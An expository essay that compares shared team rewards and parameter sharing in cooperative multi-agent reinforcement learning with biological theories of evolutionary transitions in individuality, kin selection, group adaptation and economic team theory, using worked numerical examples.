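# Shared team rewards and parameter sharing in multi-agent training, compared with evolutionary transitions in individuality

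## Background: how groups become individuals, and how teams of agents are trained

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, engineers train several AI agents to work as a team. They usually score the team as a whole, and they often run every agent on the same neural network. This looks similar to what biologists call an evolutionary transition in individuality, in which organisms that once reproduced alone become parts of a larger organism that reproduces as a whole. Single cells became animals in this way, and solitary insects became colonies. Biologists explain such transitions largely by how closely the group's members are genetically related and by the lack of competition among them.

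Some AI researchers have drawn this comparison. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, discussed cooperative multi-agent learning alongside the major transitions in evolution, and judged that collectives whose incentives a designer aligns by hand tend to be brittle in new situations. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained teams of up to nine language-model agents that shared one set of network weights, and wrote that the weights function "like a gene pool". Whether this is more than a figure of speech depends on what makes a group an individual in biology and on what training does to the agents.

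### Cells, colonies and partners

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions for a transition. First, the members must be mutually dependent, so that those whose ancestors could replicate independently can now replicate only as part of the group. Second, conflict within the group must be so slight that a biologist can treat the group as an individual maximizing its own fitness. Forming a cooperative group starts a transition but does not by itself meet either condition, and many groups stop there, without developing the division of labour and communication that would make them an integrated whole.

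Some species meet only one of the two conditions. Social aphids have negligible conflict, but a queen can still breed without her soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on one another, but 5–14% of individuals compete wastefully to become queens. West and colleagues count neither as a completed transition.

Explanations of how groups become individuals rely mainly on relatedness and inclusive fitness. *War and peace*, a review of social behaviour in infections, defines relatedness as the chance that two individuals share a gene, above the average chance in the population. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* defines inclusive fitness as an individual's effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of others, each weighted by relatedness.

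An animal's body grows from one cell, whose descendants stay together as they divide. They form a clonal group, meaning that they are genetically identical, so the relatedness between them is 1. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but it loses no inclusive fitness, because the cells that produce eggs or sperm carry the same genes. Cellular slime moulds instead form a body by gathering separate cells together. West and colleagues point out that this route has led only to part-time multicellularity, in which the cells can still live alone.

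Insect colonies are mostly families rather than clones, and the arithmetic is different. Suppose a young female can either produce *C* offspring of her own or help her mother produce *B* extra siblings. By Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, natural selection favours helping when

$$r_h B > r_o C,$$

where $r_h$ is her relatedness to the siblings and $r_o$ her relatedness to her own offspring. If the mother mated with one male for life, both values are ½ and cancel out, so selection favours helping whenever *B* exceeds *C*. That is also the point at which helping increases the colony's total output. If the mother mated with many males, the siblings are mostly half-siblings with a relatedness of ¼, and selection favours helping only when *B* exceeds twice *C*. Between those two thresholds the colony would produce more if the female helped, and she would pass on more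 of her genes by not helping. That gap is what biologists mean by conflict. A large enough benefit can still make helping worthwhile for her, but it does not close the gap, which is why West and colleagues insist that satisfying Hamilton's rule is not enough for a transition. Insect colonies with permanently sterile workers have evolved only where females mated with a single male, according to *Multicellularity in animals*, which compares that history with the single-cell start of a body.

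A family is an imperfect match for a clone. In ants, bees and wasps, males hatch from unfertilized eggs, and a worker has a relatedness of 0.5 to her own sons but only 0.25 to her brothers. She therefore gains by laying male eggs herself, though in honeybees other workers destroy them. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, argues that similar conflicts, such as over who replaces the founding queen, were present when colonies first evolved but absent when bodies did. Bourke is responding to the biologist Jacobus Boomsma, who treats equal relatedness to siblings and offspring as necessary for both transitions and concludes that it left no conflict to resolve at the start of either.

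Bourke also defines conflict in a way that will be useful for machines. Members are in conflict when each would maximize its inclusive fitness at a different value of the same trait. Body cells and reproductive cells draw on the same limited resources, so keeping the body alive trades off against producing young. But since the cells are clones, the same balance is best for all of them, so Bourke does not count this trade-off as a conflict.

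Cells and colonies are both cases of relatives joining together, which biologists call fraternal transitions. In an egalitarian transition, the partners are unrelated. For example, the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend arose when one microbe took in another of a different kind, whose descendants are now the cell's mitochondria. *Evolutionary Connectionism* attributes the original advantage of fraternal transitions to economies of scale, and that of egalitarian transitions to each partner supplying something the other lacks. Unrelated partners' interests can be aligned if they share a route into the next generation. A bacterium that reaches new hosts only through its own host's offspring can multiply only if the host does. By analogy, four agents running on one network would be candidates for a fraternal transition, and four agents built on different networks would be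 candidates for an egalitarian one.

### How a team of agents learns

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act and then scoring the result. For example, a robot might have ten minutes to find an injured person in a building. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action, or into a probability for each possible action. The rule is usually a neural network, and the network's *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers that determine its behaviour. The *reward* is a score from the training program, such as 1 if the robot finds the person in time and 0 if it does not.

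After each attempt, the training program changes the parameters so that the actions leading to a high score become more likely. One of the simplest such updates, REINFORCE, is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ after the history of observations $h$, and $G$ is the total reward that followed. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to change the parameters to make that action more probable, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. For example, suppose a network has a single parameter, which the usual S-shaped curve turns into a 50% chance of picking the left door. The robot goes left and finds the person, so $G$ is 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, the chance of going left next time rises to about 55%. If the search had failed,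 the parameter would not have changed. In practice engineers subtract an average score from $G$, so that below-average attempts make their actions less likely.

If four robots search together, each is a *member* of the team, with its own camera and movements. Engineers could give each robot an *individual reward*, 1 for the robot that finds the person and 0 for the rest. In cooperative training, they instead give every member the same *team reward*, a single number based on the team's result. The standard model of this situation is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It consists of the possible states of the world, each member's possible actions and partial observations, rules for how the world changes, and one common reward.

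*Parameter sharing* means running all four robots on one set of weights and updating it with the experience of all four. The robots can still behave differently, because a robot on the second floor and a robot in the basement feed different observations into the same network. Engineers can also add a label such as "robot 3" to each robot's observations. *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) proves that with such labels a single policy can reproduce any set of separate policies, one per label. The proof concerns what one policy can represent, and a network of limited size may still fail to learn it.

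During training, the program that computes the updates can use the floor plan, the position of every robot and the location of the injured person, but in the real building each robot has only its own observations. This arrangement is called *centralized training with decentralized execution*. The learning algorithm uses rewards to evaluate policies. As Amato (2024) points out in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, agents in these models do not use rewards to choose their actions. Once trained, they can operate where there are no rewards.

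Suppose robot A finds the person while robot D spends ten minutes searching rooms that B has already cleared. Both receive a reward of 1, so the update makes D's wandering more likely as well as A's good search. Over thousands of attempts the error tends to average out, since teams with a wandering member succeed less often, but learning is slow and noisy. Working out how much each member's actions contributed is the problem of *credit assignment*. One remedy is the *difference reward*, the team's result minus the result it would have had without that member. For D this is 1 − 1 = 0, because the team would have found the person without it.

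A recent experiment comes close to this imaginary case. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of one small language model to look for the exit in a branching maze of rooms. Each copy moved through its own duplicate of the maze and could send messages to the others. The team succeeded if any copy found the exit. A successful team scored 1 minus a penalty of up to 0.25 for the text it had generated, so a team that used half its text allowance scored 0.875. The training program ran eight separate teams on each maze and compared the teams' scores, without estimating any single member's contribution. If four teams did equally well and four failed, the program gave a weight of about +1 to everything that members of the successful teams had written, and about −1 to everything from the failed teams.

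### The proposed comparison

The resemblance between the two subjects breaks down into four correspondences, each a hypothesis to be tested.

| In team training | In biology | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parameters | Clonality | Running members on one network removes conflict between them, as genetic identity does between cells |
| Team reward | Aligned fitness | One score for all gives members a common objective, as shared reproduction does in a body or colony |
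| Roles | Cell types | Members with identical parameters specialize through their circumstances, as cells with one genome do |
| Training process | Natural selection | Updates build up traits that serve the team, as selection between groups can |

The pairing of shared parameters with clonality is the most appealing of the four, but genetic identity produces aligned fitness in biology, whereas engineers choose the network and the reward separately in training. They can give a team reward to four robots with four different networks. Amato reports that if the four update at the same time on the same experience, each network changes exactly as it would if a single learner controlled all four robots. This is because the probability of the team's joint action is the product of the members' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum in which each network appears in only one term. A common objective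 therefore does not require common parameters. Copies of one model can also have different objectives. As a control, Jha and colleagues trained such copies with individual rewards, under which an action that helps only a teammate earns the helper nothing.

In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) built relatedness into the reward. They gave each agent an artificial genotype and rewarded it with its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff, each multiplied by the fraction of genes the two agents shared. In one experiment, 64 agents with different genotypes learned separately, with no shared parameters, and came to cooperate with partners whose genetic similarity exceeded the ratio of cost to benefit, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When the fraction is 1 for every pair, each agent receives the sum of all payoffs, which is a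 team reward. In this mapping, clonality corresponds to the shared reward rather than to a shared network, which leaves open what parameter sharing corresponds to, if anything.

The likeness between roles and cell types is closer. Zarov and colleagues describe their agents as specialized only in context, not in their weights. A lead agent, which they call the CEO, writes a role description for each specialist it hires, and the specialist's own work history specializes it further. Similarly, a nerve cell and a liver cell have nearly the same genes but differ in which ones are active. But the comparison of colonies with bodies depends on a permanent division of reproductive labour. *Superorganismal anisogamy* likens queens and males to reproductive tissue and workers to body tissue, with a specialization that no individual can reverse. An agent loses its role when someone clears its context,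 and no member of the team reproduces.

"Gene pool" is a loose phrase for network weights. A gene pool contains many variants that leave different numbers of copies, whereas training adjusts one set of numbers step by step. The analogy with selection does hold for the level at which comparison takes place. Okasha, in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, stresses that selection between groups must outweigh selection within them before a group can evolve adaptations of its own. The method of Jha and colleagues compares teams only with other teams and gives all members of a team the same weight, so a member cannot gain by outdoing its teammates. Animal bodies and insect colonies evolved something like this condition, whereas here it is written into the training code.

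The table omits mutual dependence because nothing in ordinary team training obviously corresponds to it. The model that Zarov and colleagues trained scored 39.0% on a set of olympiad-level proof problems when it worked as a lead agent with up to eight specialists, and 23.8% when it worked alone. An agent does better with the team but can work without it, so in this respect the team is more like the social aphids than an animal's body.

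### Aligned interests and single agency

Whether the members' interests coincide is a separate question from whether the team is one agent. Interests coincide in biology when the same behaviour maximizes every member's inclusive fitness, and in training when the same change in behaviour raises every member's score. Okasha ties the status of organism to having adaptations, being functionally organized, and showing a certain autonomy or agency. These depend on how the whole is put together and what it does, so shared interests are not enough to establish them.

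The four robots can be free of conflict and still fail to coordinate. Under a team reward, they have no conflict in Bourke's sense. If two of them need the only charging point, who goes first is a trade-off with the same best answer for both. But if they have no radio and no label to tell them apart, all four may search the ground floor while the person lies on the third.

Biologists can often move from one question to the other because natural selection has had time to act. Where conflict is negligible, West and colleagues expect selection to build group-level adaptations. A theorem by Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen gives the conditions under which a group formally counts as a maximizing agent, but West and colleagues call this idea a heuristic and apply it trait by trait. For example, colonies of the ant *Formica exsecta* act as a unit when foraging and clearing refuse, but queen and workers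 are in conflict over the ratio of males to females. A trained team may also act as a unit in some behaviors and be in conflict over others.

The word "interest" is ambiguous when applied to machines. If the reward belongs to the learning algorithm, as Amato's distinction implies, a robot working in a real building has no reward to gain. Its "interest" could mean the result that training favoured or something the finished policy pursues, and the two may differ. It is also unclear what the goal belongs to, or what the *goal bearer* is. It could be the team, each robot, the single policy that all four robots run, or the designer, who already had the goal of finding the person before the robots were switched on.

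## Biological theory: when a group can be treated as one maximizing agent

Biologists have a formal way to decide when a group can be described as if it had a goal. It links an equation for how natural selection changes gene frequencies to the kind of optimization problem that economists use to describe an agent choosing among options. If the two match, treating the group as an agent predicts its evolution correctly. They match only under strict conditions, which are met when group members are genetically identical. Removing competition within the group meets most of these conditions, for a different reason.

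### Selection between groups and within them

The geneticist George Price found a general way to split the effect of natural selection on a population that lives in groups. If the groups are of equal size and offspring inherit their parents' genes unchanged, then

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta p = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, p_i) + \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(w_{ij}, p_{ij})\big].$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is 1 if member $j$ of group $i$ carries a certain gene and 0 otherwise, and $w_{ij}$ is that member's number of surviving offspring. The averages for group $i$ are $p_i$ and $w_i$, the average number of offspring in the whole population is $\bar{w}$, and $\Delta p$ is the change in the gene's share from one generation to the next. The term $\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, p_i)$ measures selection between groups. It is positive if groups with a higher share of carriers tend to have more offspring per member, and negative if they tend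 to have fewer. The other term measures selection within groups by comparing carriers with their own groupmates and averaging over all groups.

An invented example shows how the two can oppose each other. Two groups, East and West, have four animals each, with three cooperators in East and one in West. Each animal has 2 offspring plus 4 times the fraction of cooperators in its group, but helping reduces a cooperator's total by 1. In East, the cooperators have 4 offspring each and the other animal has 5, an average of 4.25. In West, the cooperator has 2 and the others have 3 each, an average of 2.75.

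The average across both groups is 3.5 offspring per individual. East is 0.75 above that average, and its fraction of cooperators is 0.25 above the overall 0.50. West is below by the same amounts. The between-group covariance is therefore 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. Within each group, cooperators have fewer offspring than the rest, and the within-group covariance is −0.1875. The two covariances cancel, so cooperators make up 14 of the 28 offspring and their share stays at 0.50.

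Suppose that the members of each group divide its offspring equally, so that every animal in East counts as having 4.25 and every animal in West 2.75. A cooperator no longer has fewer offspring than its groupmates, so the within-group term is zero and the cooperators' share rises to about 0.554. Suppose instead that the same eight animals sort into two clonal groups, one all cooperators and one all non-cooperators. The within-group term is again zero, because groupmates no longer differ. The groups now differ far more from each other, with 5 offspring per animal in the cooperating group and 2 in the other, and the cooperators' share rises to about 0.714.

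| Arrangement | Change from between-group selection | Change from within-group selection | New share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed groups, unequal offspring | +0.054 | −0.054 | 0.500 |
| Mixed groups, offspring shared equally | +0.054 | 0 | 0.554 |
| Clonal groups | +0.214 | 0 | 0.714 |

The same result follows from Hamilton's rule. Counting the animal itself, a cooperator in the mixed groups lives on average among 62.5% cooperators and a non-cooperator among 37.5%. The difference, 0.25, is the relatedness. The benefit of 4, multiplied by 0.25, exactly equals the cost of 1. In the clonal groups relatedness is 1, and the benefit easily outweighs the cost. *Price's equation made clear* treats this agreement as general, presenting kin selection and group selection as two descriptions of one process, and concludes that biologists spent decades arguing over very little.

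### The group's problem, and six tests

An optimization program consists of a strategy, the set of all available strategies, and an objective function that scores each of them. Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, write one for groups. The agent is the group, its strategy is its phenotype $\pi$ (its form and behaviour), and the strategy set $P$ contains every phenotype that a group could have. For the objective they take the group's expected reproductive success, $W$. The group's problem is then

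$$\max_{\pi \in P} W(\pi).$$

Treating a group as an agent does not require that objective. Gardner and Grafen chose it because earlier writers on superorganisms had, and they leave open whether a different objective might work for more kinds of group. The program also defines a problem without implying that the group solves it.

So far, treating a group as a maximizing agent is only a way of talking. To justify it, Gardner and Grafen looked for correspondences between the optimization program and Price's equation. Their model is a best case for adaptation. It assumes a very large population of groups that do not interact, with no mutation and no genes that distort inheritance to get into more than half of the eggs or sperm. A group is optimal if no available phenotype would give it more offspring.

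| | If … | then … | Clonal groups | Competition repressed | General case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | all groups are optimal | no gene is expected to change in frequency | holds | holds | fails |
| II | all groups are optimal | no new variant can spread while rare | holds | holds | fails |
| III | all groups fall equally short | no gene is expected to change in frequency | holds | holds | fails |
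| IV | all groups fall equally short | at least one new variant would spread while rare | holds | fails | fails |
| V | groups differ in how close they are to optimal | each gene's expected change is its covariance with the group's relative success | holds | holds | fails |
| VI | no gene is expected to change and no rare variant can spread | every group is optimal | holds | fails | fails |

Clonal groups pass all six tests. Groupmates carry the same genes, so no gene can outcompete another within a group, and the success of whole groups determines whether each gene becomes more or less common. The proof of IV starts with a population whose groups all fall equally short of the best possible group, then introduces a few copies of the genotype that produces the best one. Each carrier lives among identical carriers, so they form the best possible group and the genotype spreads. Gardner and Grafen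 find no mathematical difference in this respect between a clonal group and an individual organism.

Under repression of competition, groupmates may differ genetically, but they all have the same expected number of offspring. Some can still end up sterile, because their actual numbers of offspring may differ. Selection again acts only between groups, which is enough for I, II, III and V.

It is not enough for IV, because a rare variant cannot produce the better group on its own. Suppose that a new gene makes its carrier dig, and that a burrow needs at least two diggers. Among clones, every member of the first group with the gene digs, so the group gets a burrow. In a group of unrelated animals, the rare gene turns up in only one member, whose digging achieves nothing. The gene therefore has no advantage, even though every group would do better with a burrow. Correspondence VI depends on IV,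 so it fails too, and a population can be stable against any rare variant while still short of its optimum. Team theorists call a similar case a person-by-person optimum, which is a set of policies that no single member can improve by changing alone.

This suggests a biological counterpart for parameter sharing, which had none in the experiment by Rosseau and colleagues. Clonality removes competition and lets one change reach every member at once. A team reward resembles the first effect because no robot can score more than its teammates, and a shared network resembles the second because one change to the weights alters how all four robots act. The parallel is loose because training programs can also update four separate networks at the same time. They also usually make small changes, whereas the proof of IV assumes that the best variant is available to introduce.

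If groupmates can differ both in their genes and in their expected offspring, Gardner and Grafen cannot prove any of the six. For example, East has more cooperators and more offspring than West, so V predicts that the cooperators' share will rise by 0.054, but it doesn't change. III also fails. If East and West each had two cooperators, the groups would be equally successful, but each non-cooperator would have 4 offspring and each cooperator 3, so the cooperators' share would fall from 0.50 to about 0.43.

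Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, draws the same dividing line using the geneticist R. A. Fisher's theorem that the rise in average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. The version for groups holds only if there is no selection within them. In the clonal version of the example, the variance in group success is 2.25. Dividing this by the mean of 3.5 gives a predicted rise in average output of 0.64, which matches the actual rise from 3.5 to 4.14. The same calculation for the original mixed groups predicts a rise of 0.16, which does not occur. Gardner gives the Portuguese man-of-war, a jellyfish-like colony of clonal units with almost no genetic variation, as an example of a group that qualifies.

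No real group is completely free of internal selection. Gardner and Grafen reply that the theory of individual adaptation also rests on idealizations, such as perfectly fair inheritance, and still works well. They would speak of group adaptation where internal selection is negligible, as it is for most traits of honeybee colonies. For most species, they think it safer to attribute adaptation to individuals.

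### Colonies with queens and workers

Their model treats all individuals as interchangeable when the population is counted, so it has no permanent castes, although the word "superorganism" was first used for insect colonies that have them. In *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, Twyman and Gardner (2025) model colonies that do have castes, each with one queen and a fixed number of sterile workers. Only the queen's genes go directly into the next generation, so there is no selection within the colony. They then ask what happens when different members' genes determine the colony's phenotype.

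All six correspondences hold if the queen's genes determine the colony's traits. The workers are then in effect an extension of her body, and the result matches the one already known for single organisms. Twyman and Gardner include this case to explore the logic, not as a realistic picture of a colony.

The six also hold if the workers' genes determine the phenotype, or if queen and workers share control, but there is a catch in V. Workers leave no offspring, so a gene that makes them build a better nest can spread only if the queen tends to carry it too. Under worker control, the response to selection is a product:

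$$\Delta p = \beta \, r \, \mathrm{Var}(p_{\text{queen}}),$$

where $\beta$ is the effect of the workers' genes on the colony's relative success, $r$ is the relatedness between queen and workers, and the last factor is the genetic variation among queens. If $r$ is zero, V is still true but empty: the covariance is zero, and so is the change. Better colonies may be possible, and selection cannot build them out of the workers' genes. Any relatedness above zero removes the problem. With the other factors unchanged, halving $r$ halves the response without changing its direction. Under shared control the condition applies to the workers' contribution only.

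This helps to explain why queens evolved to mate with several males in many insect lineages that began with singly mated queens. According to Twyman and Gardner's analysis, once the castes are fixed, selection can favour what is good for the colony without high relatedness. Multiple mating can then spread if it helps the colony, for instance by giving the queen enough sperm to produce a larger workforce.

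A trained team could meet the same obstacle. If engineers train three robots on the team's results and leave the fourth on a fixed network, the team's successes and failures will not improve what the fourth robot does. All four still share an objective in the sense that they are scored by the same number. But building up useful behaviour depends on whether the results feed back into the parameters that produce it.

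The new result is as fragile as the original. If workers lay some eggs or a second queen joins the colony, selection within it returns and all six correspondences fail. Biologists have found complete reproductive monopoly by a single queen only in some stingless bees and some ants. The model also leaves out sex differences, and therefore conflicts over the sex ratio.

Gardner and Grafen tested a population by introducing rare variant individuals. Twyman and Gardner instead introduced rare variant colonies, fully formed, as might happen when a colony migrates from elsewhere. They suggest that the same change could make IV hold under repression of competition, because a group that already has two diggers would prosper and spread. The failure of IV therefore depends partly on how new variants arrive, which is a matter of the population's circumstances rather than of conflict inside its groups.

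### What the criticism changes

Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, had already doubted that IV separates clones from other groups. A better body may also need several mutations at once, and Grafen's earlier proof for individuals assumes that these mutations occur together. Okasha and Paternotte see no objection in principle to assuming the same for groups, though it may be less realistic there.

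Their main criticism concerns the phrase "no gene is expected to change in frequency", which can refer to only the genes present in the population or to every gene that could conceivably be there. Gardner and Grafen's results for clones require the narrow reading, while Grafen's earlier work on individuals used the broad one. Switching between the two readings reverses the ranking.

In a clonal group, one member may have more offspring because its neighbours happen to feed it more. Groupmates have the same genes, so on the narrow reading there is nothing for selection to change. But if the well-fed member had carried a neutral mutation, that mutation would have become more common. On the broad reading, I and III therefore fail for clones unless groupmates also have equal expected offspring. Both hold for groups with repressed competition, because no gene of any kind can become more common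 relative to another when all members do equally well.

On the narrow reading, the problem arises for competitively repressed groups. Okasha and Paternotte imagine a population with two genotypes, A and B, in groups of the form AAAA, BBBB and AABB. The mixed groups do best, and the two uniform kinds do as well as each other. The population can then be at an equilibrium where groups differ in success but no gene changes in frequency, because the most successful groups contain as many As as Bs. This contradicts V. Clonal groups cannot produce this case because it requires a mixed group.

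Both readings still require that members not compete with one another. Okasha and Paternotte prove that, on the broad reading and granting their view of IV, the correspondences hold if and only if fitness is equal within every group. Whether clones or groups with repressed competition are the purer case depends on the definition used, and they decline to say which definition is better.

They also ask whether the correspondences can hold for the wrong reason. The biologist George C. Williams distinguished a fleet herd of deer from a herd of fleet deer. If each deer runs fast to save itself, the herd is fast too, but its speed did not evolve to benefit the herd. Sober and Wilson (2011), in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, give a similar example. If every herd of zebras is uniformly fast or uniformly slow, all the variation in success lies between herds, even though each zebra's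 survival depends only on its own speed. Price's equation would count this as selection between groups. *Beyond formal equivalence* argues more generally that the equation's two terms do not by themselves show at which level the causes operate.

One remedy is to estimate separately how an animal's success depends on its own genes and on those of its group. In the mixed East and West, the estimates are exact. An animal's own cooperation changes its number of offspring by −1, and being in a group made up wholly of cooperators adds 4. The two effects cannot be separated in the clonal groups, because an animal's type always matches its group's type. An observer sees only a net advantage of 3, and could not tell cooperators who help one another from fast zebras who merely live together.

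Okasha and Paternotte therefore propose a counterfactual test: if some members' genes were changed so that groupmates differed, would an animal's own genes then directly affect its success? If not, some mechanism must be keeping success equal within the group, and the correspondences held for the right reason. The clonal cooperators fail this demanding test. Although their group's high output does come from mutual help, a non-cooperator placed among them would have 5 offspring to their 4. A team reward passes the equivalent test. If an engineer replaced one robot's network with a worse one, the team's score might drop, but only by the same amount for all four robots.

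Another objection comes from Sober and Wilson, who think the theory is too strict in requiring no selection at all within the group. They would call a trait a group adaptation whenever selection between groups dominated its evolution. Cooperation that spread to nearly every animal would qualify, even if cooperators lost out within their groups along the way. Clarke, in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, compares the two positions and finds neither inconsistent. Where to put the threshold is a choice of concept, but that choice doesn't change whether a given group has internal conflict. A biologist can treat the group as a single individual without distorting the predictions only if it has no such conflict.

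### Having an agenda without reaching an optimum

The rest of the comparison depends less on the threshold than on Gardner and Grafen's distinction between group adaptation and group optimality. A group adaptation is a trait that selection has shaped as if to maximize the group's success. Group optimality is how close the group comes to that maximum. In the example, a group of four cooperators has 5 offspring per animal, so East, with 4.25, reaches 85% of the optimum and West reaches 55%. These figures do not show that either group has adaptations. A herd of fast deer may be highly successful by accident. Conversely, a clonal group may have traits that evolved for the group's benefit and still do badly, because selection has not had enough time or the right variants have not appeared. Policing has to be in place before group adaptation can begin, so by this definition it is not itself a group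 adaptation.

Gardner explains the distinction with the theologian William Paley's argument about pocket watches. A broken watch does not keep time, but anyone who opens it can see from the arrangement of its parts that it is for keeping time. On this view, evidence of purpose comes from how the parts fit together, not from how well the whole performs. By the same standard, finding the injured person in 95% of searches does not show that a team of robots is organized for that purpose, and a team that often fails may still be organized for it.

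The correspondences also imply less about optima than they appear to. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, point out that the correspondences hold however few phenotypes are available, so the "optimum" may be the better of two poor options. The correspondences also hold when selection never makes the best phenotype universal. For example, if the best phenotype requires two different versions of a gene, one from each parent, animals with both versions will keep producing some inferior offspring with two copies of the same version. This argument is about individual organisms, for which Grafen first proved the correspondences, but the correspondences are no stronger when proved for groups. Whether selection usually gets close to the optimum is an empirical question. Okasha and Paternotte suggest that the correspondences may be more useful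 as axioms, a list of conditions that any measure of fitness must satisfy.

According to Clarke, the theorem does allow a change of perspective. Biologists who study the evolution of pigs count each pig once and ignore the millions of cells inside it. They lose nothing by this, because selection among the cells is negligible and whatever benefits the pig benefits all its cells. If groups of pigs became equally free of internal competition, biologists could count each group once and describe it as pursuing its own reproductive success. That description would be correct in that it predicted which genes would spread. It could be correct even if nothing in the group represented reproductive success as a goal and the group had far fewer offspring than it could.

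## Economic and control theory: what one common payoff does and does not guarantee

The biological theory starts with the spread of genes and works towards a group with an objective, whereas economists and control engineers start by assuming that all members of a team have one payoff, as they do under a team reward. They then study what the members should do when each has different information. A common payoff removes conflict over what the team should achieve, but it does not ensure that the members will find the best policies, or even that anyone could compute them.

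### One payoff, different information

*Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) presents the team as a particularly simple form of organization and a first step towards analysing more complicated ones. Marschak's collaborator Radner (2018) places team theory between the theory of individual decisions and the theory of games. A team has several decision-makers, as a game does, but they all have the same interests and beliefs. They differ in what they control and what they know.

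Suppose that $x$ is the state of the world, and that member $i$ observes $y_i$ and acts on it by a policy $\gamma_i$. The team's problem is

$$\max_{\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_n} \mathrm{E}\big[u(x, \gamma_1(y_1), \dots, \gamma_n(y_n))\big].$$

Each member has its own policy, but all members share one payoff, $u$. A *team optimum* is a set of policies that maximizes $u$. A *person-by-person optimum*, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, requires only that no member can increase $u$ by changing its own policy alone.

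Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, credit a 1972 book by Marschak and Radner with the observation that every team optimum is also a person-by-person optimum. If one member could improve the team's result by changing alone, that result would not be the best. But a person-by-person optimum is not always a team optimum, so a natural way to improve a team, adjusting one member at a time until no adjustment helps, can stop short of the best result.

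Agents that take turns adjusting to each other sometimes reach the team optimum. Suppose that two robots must together push a crate a distance $x$, and that their penalty is the square of the distance by which they miss. $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each robot measures it with an independent, normally distributed error that has the same mean and variance. A robot working alone should push by half its reading. If robot 1 does so, robot 2 does best to push by a quarter of its own reading. Robot 1 should then change to three eighths, robot 2 to five sixteenths, and so on until both are close to one third. This is the team optimum, because a single controller with both readings would also push by a third of each.

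A theorem of Radner's explains why. Radner and Marschak circulated the work in 1955 as a discussion paper, *Team Decision Problems*, and it appeared in a journal in 1962. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) gives a modern version for static teams, in which no member's action affects what another observes. If actions can vary continuously and the payoff is smooth and concave in all the actions together, then, under some technical conditions, a person-by-person optimum is a team optimum. A concave payoff is like a landscape with a single hill. At a person-by-person optimum, the ground is level in each member's direction. Because the ground is smooth, it is then level in every direction, which happens only at the top of the hill. One of Radner's original technical conditions fails in some applications, according to *Optimal Solutions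 to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018), and later authors relaxed it.

Smoothness is essential. Suppose two robots lift a table from opposite ends, and the payoff is the height of the lower end, up to one metre. If both hold their ends at 30 centimetres, neither can improve the payoff by lifting alone, although lifting together would improve it. The robots are stuck because the payoff, though concave, is not smooth where the two heights are equal.

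Even for static teams, the general decision problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance efficiently. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* contrasts this result, proved by John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans, with Radner's special case, in which all quantities are normally distributed, the cost function is quadratic and linear policies are optimal.

### When one member's action informs another

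In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen constructed a team problem with normal distributions and quadratic costs in which linear policies are not the best. It differs from Radner's case in that one member's action affects what the other observes. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, set it out as follows. A starting state $X_0$ has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The first controller sees it exactly and adds $U_1$, giving $X_1 = X_0 + U_1$. The second controller sees $X_1$ only through noise with a variance of 1, and subtracts $U_2$. The team wants the final state to be near zero, and pays for the first controller's effort but not for the second's:

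$$J = \mathrm{E}\big[k^2 U_1^2 + (X_1 - U_2)^2\big].$$

In the classic case, where $\sigma$ is 5 and $k$ is 0.2, the best pair of linear policies has a total cost of about 0.96. The first controller barely moves the state, and the second subtracts slightly less than its noisy reading. If the first controller instead moves every positive starting state to +5 and every negative one to −5, the second only has to distinguish between those two values, which are so far apart that the noise almost never prevents it. The total cost falls to about 0.40, nearly all of it from the first controller's effort.

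The first controller's action is thus both a push and a message. A searching robot could similarly signal which rooms it has cleared by leaving their doors open. The message is useful only if the other member interprets it correctly. If the first controller adopts the two-value policy while the second keeps its linear one, the cost rises to about 1.37. If only the second changes, the cost rises above 10. The linear pair is therefore a person-by-person optimum, even though its cost is more than twice that of a known alternative and the controllers have no conflict.

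Researchers have looked for the exact optimum for decades. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, derived two coupled equations that person-by-person optimal policies must satisfy, and solved them numerically. Lu and Li then found that linear policies are always best if $\sigma$ is at most ½, and that for larger $\sigma$ they are best exactly when $k$, which sets the penalty on effort, is large enough. With $\sigma$ at 5, their formula puts the threshold for $k$ at about 1.98, far above the classic value of 0.2.

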